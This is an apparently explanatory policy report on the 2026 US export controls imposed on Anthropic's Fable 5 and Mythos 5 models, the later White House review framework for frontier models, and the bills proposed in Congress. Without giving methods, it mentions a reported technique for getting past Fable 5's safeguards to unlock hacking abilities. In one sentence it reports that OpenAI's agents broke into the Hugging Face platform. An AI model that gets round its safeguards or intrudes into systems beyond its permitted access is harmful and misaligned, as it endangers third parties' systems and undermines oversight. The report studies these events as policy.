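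At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A French engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on a work visa would therefore have lost access, while a French colleague with a green card could legally have kept it.

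Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everybody that day. Applying for licences was hardly practical, because Lutnick had demanded an "individually-validated license". That kind of licence makes sense for a machine going to a named buyer, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick waived the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls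 on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from July 1. It was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

### What Anthropic gave in return

In his letter of June 26, Lutnick mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and on the release of its models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic published the details on June 30. It promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its technical staff help test them. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant weaknesses in its safeguards, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some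 of this cooperation had begun nearly two years earlier, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the order.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. The scale would measure how far a weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily other people could discover it. In June, Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the reported weakness was and, without such a scale, had no agreed way to settle the question.

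The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. When that happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests are blocked, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra safety was worth it.

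The new classifier restricts what Fable 5 will do for all users, regardless of nationality. If the government lifted the order because of the classifier, then restricting what the model does solved a problem that officials had tried to solve by restricting who could use it.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its evidence, so its case is known mostly from Lutnick's letter and from people speaking on its behalf. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the weakness was enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in an interview with Fox Business. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other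 companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. The company also disputed the danger, citing its own tests of other models. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

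Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That agreement would be striking because the Commerce Department issued the order, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

Independent support came from an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders without much affecting attackers, and that other models could do what had worried the government. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, which helps security teams as well as hackers, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations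 into complete automated attacks.

The letter soon had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of information security, according to SC Media. Some people in the industry criticized it. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter's statements contradicted one another and pointed out that Mythos was closed to most defenders anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order too, but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had previously described as a threat.

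The strongest part of Anthropic's case is the comparison with other models, especially Kimi K2.7, which a foreign intelligence service can download and run without anyone's permission. If Kimi could do everything described in Amazon's report, the order denied such a service very little. However, the comparison covers only the abilities in that report, and officials may have feared that someone would use the weakness to make Fable 5 do more than the report showed. Anthropic conceded that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques.

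On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing evidence. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

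The question of equal treatment mattered more because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities.

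Yet on the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a few approved customers, at the government's request. So Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. A simpler explanation for the difference in treatment is that OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic did not. If so, the order was partly a means of forcing cooperation, rather than purely a judgement that foreigners are dangerous.

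### The letter and its two legal grounds

Lutnick's "is informed" letter took effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. BIS had sent such letters before, including to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Letters about chips have typically concerned particular Chinese customers whom officials suspected of weapons work. According to Just Security, this type of letter was familiar, but the order's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

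Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

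Under the Act, several departments are supposed to identify such technologies together, with a period for public comment. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. If Commerce had followed the process, it would have had to explain what a control on Fable 5 could achieve while Kimi remained available.

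Commerce also left some doubt about exactly what it was controlling. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly fits this definition, because the engine is the other item. Lutnick did not name an item for which Fable 5 was necessary. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

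The second ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The government had a reasonable factual argument here, since military hackers would plausibly want a model that finds software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern some basis.

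But a rule about a few countries' intelligence services is a strange basis for a ban on Canadians. The best reply is that spies hide their identities. A Russian officer could open an account in Toronto or recruit someone who already has one, so a control limited to Russia could be evaded. But the same officer could also use a stolen American account, which the order did not cover. And if the mere possibility of diversion is enough to justify a ban, the regulation's list of countries has no purpose, because almost anyone could pass almost anything on.

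### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order also depended on treating a customer's use of a model as an export of the model. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting someone use ordinary software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

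Under the opinions, nobody exports an American company's engineering program if an architect in Munich uses it through a web browser. The architect uploads a drawing and gets back a calculation, while the program stays on a server in Virginia. A Fable 5 customer in Munich sends a prompt and gets back an answer in much the same way.

Commerce could try to distinguish the two cases by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Enough answers might give a foreign laboratory something close to the model itself. But the Harvard Law Review argues that a skilled programmer can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. Because distillation takes so many prompts, it might justify limits on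 bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from asking ten questions about a contract.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also qualify for an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. That argument looks weaker because, although many people could use Fable 5, nobody outside Anthropic could obtain a copy.

The deemed-export rule does apply to model weights, so the order had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly. These employees were also among the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could be counterproductive and would make it harder for American AI companies to recruit abroad. Lutnick's second letter restored their access to Mythos 5.

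Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to require licenses for remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In December 2025, the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) said in support of the bill that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. When Commerce issued the June 2026 order, it acted as if it already had such authority over models.

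The bill had not cleared the Senate by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and chip-making equipment to Congress's annual defence package. The remote access bill was not among them, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

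The bureau's own opinions and later actions are better evidence of what existing law means than an unfinished bill, since legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies and others from renting powerful American chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers need a licence to ship the chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to such customers, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The rule did not declare the rental itself to be an export.

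The November rule also differs from the June order in whom it targets and how quickly it takes effect. It concerns customers with ties to 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Data centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS may have found hardware easier to police than prompts. Still, the rule shows that BIS could write a narrower control on remote access when it had time.

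### The lawsuit that nobody decided

The order's legal basis was doubtful, but a challenger could still lose. Challengers to a federal agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges cancel decisions that are arbitrary or poorly supported by evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from this kind of review.

A challenger may still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court confined it to cases where the agency also violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A claim that an agency merely adopted a doubtful reading of the law will usually fail.

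Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company with developers in Canada, faced this law when it sued on June 23. It asked a court in Washington to cancel the order, and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it in the meantime (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). According to MLex, Legion alleged that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the President's emergency economic powers and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Administrative Procedure Act claim had to overcome the exemption. Legion could have argued that the exemption protects only decisions made under the export statute, and that an order about something other than exports is not such a decision. A court would then have had to decide whether remote use is an export.

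Legion's claim about its losses was less convincing. In its complaint, Legion called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform, but the model had been available for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, as TechSpot points out, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Legion also feared losing ground to competitors, but every competitor that used Fable 5 lost it the same day. Legion's argument would have been much stronger if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, because American rivals without foreign staff would have kept the model while Legion's Canadian developers lost it.

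Legion dropped the suit after access returned, and no judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that without clear rules any company building on American AI remains exposed to the same "arbitrary disruption", according to her law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic was better placed to challenge the order, because Lutnick had addressed it to the company and the models were its own, but it chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other businesses may also get faster results from talking to regulators than from suing them. That is probably sound advice for any one company, but if they all follow it, the limits of the government's power will remain unclear.

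### The reaction of allied governments

The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and was still evaluating the models. The US government therefore lost the help of one of the few outside bodies that could assess how serious the reported weakness was.

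Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" response, according to Newsday (2026). Macron warned that American AI companies might lose value if their government could switch off access at will, and promised more money for French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to "mutual interest", arguing that Europe and America depend on each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026).

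Lutnick responded at the summit by proposing privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, warned that Washington could remove an ally from the list as easily as it had added it. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain seek guarantees of access from the US government itself instead of relying on contracts with AI companies. Legion's experience supports this, since its contract did not protect it from an export control. But a guarantee between governments would also need some penalty for breaking it, and a country that depends on American models may be unable to impose one.

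European politicians used the order to argue for technological independence. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, objected to building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The order strengthened a plan the European Commission had already announced to reduce dependence on American technology. It may also have helped China. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that unreliable access will push some countries towards open-weight models, many of the most popular of which are Chinese.

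Lifting the order did not fully restore the earlier arrangements. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times. The June order was no longer in force, so it cannot have required this, but it may have made Anthropic more cautious about sharing new models abroad.

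### Whether nationality tracked the danger

A rule based on nationality can help only if foreigners are more likely than Americans to misuse the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 users is an attacker, that all attackers are foreign, and that 70 per cent of honest users are also foreign. The order would shut out about 7,000 honest people for each attacker it stopped. Even then, a foreign user would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being an attacker, compared with 1 in 10,000 for users overall.

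These assumptions favour the order, because some attackers are American and some foreign attackers would borrow an American's account. The order still shuts out many honest users because "foreign" describes most of the world. If the rule covered only a short list of countries, home to 60 per cent of the attackers and 2 per cent of the honest users, it would shut out about 333 honest people for each attacker stopped. That ratio is far better, but the rule would miss four attackers in ten.

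The case for the order was even weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, and the danger was that someone might exploit that weakness to reach abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for vetted partners. Those partners already had the abilities through Mythos 5, so the flaw gave no new reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Officials may have worried separately that a foreign partner would pass its access on, but justifying the order on that ground would have required evidence about the partner.

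Barring foreign cybersecurity defenders from the models also puts Americans at risk. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argued that the failure of major European banks would hurt the United States (Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*). Attackers can break into a weakly defended foreign company and use its connections to reach an American one.

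Swire thought the administration's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and that export control was merely the available legal tool. This reading fits the events of June 12, when officials began by asking Anthropic to take Fable 5 down altogether. Export law gave them no direct power over American customers, but an order barring foreigners cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

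If Swire is right, the government had a better defence of its actions than the one it gave. Officials who learn on a Friday of a weakness in a very popular model, and do not yet know how serious it is, might reasonably want the model offline for a few days while they find out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by statute. But a temporary recall would apply openly to everyone. It would need evidence about the model rather than about foreigners, and it should end once the tests are finished.

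By June 26 the government had largely stopped using nationality to decide who could use Mythos 5. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could use it, for example, because Lutnick's exemption covered the bank's foreign employees. Officials instead decided access by organisation, which gave them someone to hold responsible for misuse. Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, came back later, presumably because nobody had vetted its users.

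Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the company did this to comply with the directive. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality in future, it could obey a similar order without cutting off most of its American customers, but all its users might have to give up more personal information. Officials would also face less pressure to end such an order quickly, because the people who lost access would mostly be foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

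## Customers approved by the White House, and the statutes proposed instead

Ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government test their strongest models before release. It also gave officials a role in choosing the first customers. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any plan to license AI. OpenAI released its next models that summer under an improvised version of this process, and critics concluded that the United States had begun to license frontier AI without a law.

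### The order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer unsure whether its model counts can ask the government.

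The order describes a staged release for covered models. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The model then goes to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps select and that may use the model before the general public. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access, and the order doesn't say how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public does.

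The final executive order was milder than earlier drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft gave the government 90 days, and that an early draft reportedly would have made the process mandatory.

Early access is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure. The order separately directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations struggle to qualify for the trusted access schemes that AI companies run themselves, and a government list could in principle correct that. But A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners, so a rural hospital would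 not know what it had to prove. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so the hospital could not rely on it in court if officials turned it down.

Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section itself therefore creates no licence, but it does not stop an agency from demanding one under another law, and a separate clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department therefore broke no rule in the order when it used export law against Anthropic on June 12, although most developers would not have expected this from reading the order.

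### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the planned launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. By the next day, Altman had told employees in a memo that the rollout would be limited and that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got access on June 26.

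Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, as did an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name any of the companies at the launch.

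The government had some reason to be careful. Anthropic had judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for wide release, and Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well on one test of hacking ability while producing only a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI placed Sol below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

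The reason for also limiting the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, is less clear. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, which customers could already use. Officials could answer that all three new models improved strongly on another hacking test when given more time to reason. Still, nobody has publicly explained why a small business had to wait for Luna, whose main attractions were speed and a low price.

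OpenAI objected to the arrangement but accepted it as the quickest way to a broad release. It said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because such control keeps the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and partners abroad.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview.

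On the day of the release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Thirteen days is fairly quick, but nobody can judge whether the process was fair without knowing who the 20 customers were, why officials accepted them and what OpenAI changed.

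### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had hoped the June order would soon lead to a repeatable process. The administration completed its framework by August 1. Three days later, it went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The companies could not scan or photograph the framework, so even the attendees relied partly on memory.

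Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. A source paraphrased the definition to Axios as "you know what I mean". Open-weight models are outside the framework, which explicitly states that it does not restrict them once they are released.

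During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Its own employees have limited access. Nolan notes that this would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI had overlooked. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They asked developers to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

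The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret. Adversaries could learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. But these reasons do not justify hiding which office a developer should contact, how officials choose trusted partners or what a rejected company can do. Judges in the encryption cases wanted clear standards, a short deadline and prompt court review. The framework appears to offer only the deadline, and only for the first stage.

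In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the campaign. CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on September 10.

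### Who counts as a trusted partner

By the end of June the government had approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 and, separately, more than 100 companies and agencies for Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI also had their own lists of vetted users. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and CNBC reported that it would also bring the companies' lists under government control. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partners they admitted to their cybersecurity schemes. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said that participation was voluntary.

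If CNBC's sources were right, the clearinghouse had begun choosing customers, a job the June order did not mention. The order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real and help distribute patches. Those tasks give officials a reason to know who has a powerful model, since two companies may otherwise waste effort on the same flaw. But officials could learn that from a list of users, without the power to veto anyone on it.

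After the August meeting, even the companies that attended did not know who would qualify, or whether an allied government could. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Britain did not reply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

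The list may also reward developers that join the framework. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Many AI developers also sell security products, so trusted-partner status could matter to them as customers of other developers.

### Later releases and the September accord

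By September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk level on the company's own scale. GPT-5.6 had stayed below that level, so the argument for early testing was stronger for Astra. Yet people in the industry told Axios that month that they still did not know basic things, including how to approach the government and who reviews the models.

Since October, Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed applications for the highest tier of Anthropic's Mythos scheme. The government may well know of dangers to power grids and similar systems that Anthropic does not. Anthropic announced the arrangement and published its own entry requirements, so applicants know that the government is involved, but they have no published account of what the government looks for.

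On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord addresses models breaking into other people's computers, but none of its commitments deals with which customers may use a model.

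The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). On December 3, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, and that their board committees should meet to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the audits are thorough, the government would have less need to limit customers while it does its own checks, though the accord does not oblige it to stop limiting them.

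### Whether participation is voluntary

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one because the export controls on Anthropic serve as an "implicit threat" to every developer that might refuse a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

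The White House disputed Axios' report that it had approved GPT-5.6. An official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Some evidence supports the official. Levi and colleagues note that the order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off Fable 5, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all its cooperation. A developer may also want government testers because they know about threats it cannot see and their involvement may protect it from blame later.

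But OpenAI's cooperation is different from its agreement to the customer limit. It had planned an open launch and said publicly that it disliked the limit, then accepted it two weeks after the government shut down a product made by its competitor Anthropic. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that shutdown came after Anthropic refused a request. Anyone at OpenAI who believed Sacks would have known that if OpenAI refused, its product might be shut down too.

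A threat does not have to be certain to work. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18. Suppose a company weighs 13 days of delay against the chance *p* of an 18-day shutdown, and suppose a day of shutdown costs *k* times as much as a day of delay. It should accept the delay if

*p* × 18 × *k* > 13

If a lost day costs the same either way, the company should give in only when *p* exceeds 72 per cent. But a shutdown usually costs more, because customers have already built products on the model and may leave. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to about 24 per cent. The calculation leaves out the civil and criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened and the uncertainty on June 12 about how long the order would last. Both would lower the threshold further.

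The doubts about whether export law covers a hosted model did little to weaken the threat, because no court had ruled on them and a company that won a lawsuit a year later would still have lost the sales. Lawyers had predicted something like this from the text of the June order alone. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* said participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

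American courts have treated officials' informal requests as coercion before. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court treated the practice as unlawful censorship because people seldom disregard an official's veiled threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing someone's speech. An AI developer could use these cases only if releasing a model counts as speech, which no court has settled. The developer would also have to be willing to sue the officials who review its next model.

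The order is therefore voluntary, but the word is misleading when applied to OpenAI's position in late June. The administration could make the word more accurate by promising in writing not to use export controls against a developer merely for declining a review. It could still use them when it has evidence of danger.

Critics also point to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute between the two over military uses of AI and bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. The Center for American Progress argues that this history leaves little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. A court in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation in August, and a court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September. The designation is good evidence that relations between Anthropic and the government were hostile,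 but weaker evidence that hostility explains the limits on access. It came from a different department and under different powers from the June export order, and OpenAI also faced a customer limit, even though it had signed a contract with the Pentagon.

### Favouritism and established companies

The Center for American Progress describes two ways officials could misuse the trusted partner list, though it does not claim that either has happened. Before an election, the administration might secretly admit the Republican National Committee and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It might also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. If the list is secret, the public cannot rule out such misuse, and honest officials cannot clear themselves of suspicion.

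Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, similarly objected to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" of the GPT-5.6 preview. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned when Trump signed the June order that the partner lists could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

The value of a place on the list depends on how long other customers have to wait. Thirteen days is a modest head start, but the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. If partners had each new model to themselves for two months and a new one arrived every four months, they would have better tools than their competitors half the time. A security firm on the list could use that advantage to win clients from an equally trustworthy firm that did not know how to apply.

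The companies that attended the August meeting know roughly what the government wants, while smaller developers have to guess. Some smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Nolan also reports the opposite view, that exclusion may help companies trying to catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, depending on the developer. A company that publishes its weights for researchers loses little by staying outside a 30-day review, whereas one that wants to sell to banks may need the review to reassure them.

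Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. He was talking about new regulation, but a private framework that the largest developers helped edit carries the same risk. According to Axios, the industry returned a draft with its proposed changes before the White House finished the text.

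Publication would remove some of these problems with little harm to security. The government could publish its criteria immediately and the names of the partners later. Delaying the names would be reasonable because Anthropic's first partners had worried that attackers would target them. The government could also report how many applicants it refused and what kinds of organisation they were.

### Emergency powers in Congress

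Members of Congress introduced two bills on July 23, 2026 that would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish safety information and report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. It also provides for independent audits.

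The bill's emergency section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal trial court in Washington and on to the appeals court there. Congress would receive a copy of every order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

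Trahan says AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency", away from the secrecy of national security. The bill gives the emergency power to the Commerce Department, which is civilian but issued the secretive order of June 12. The hearing and the reports to Congress would therefore protect developers more than the choice of agency would.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

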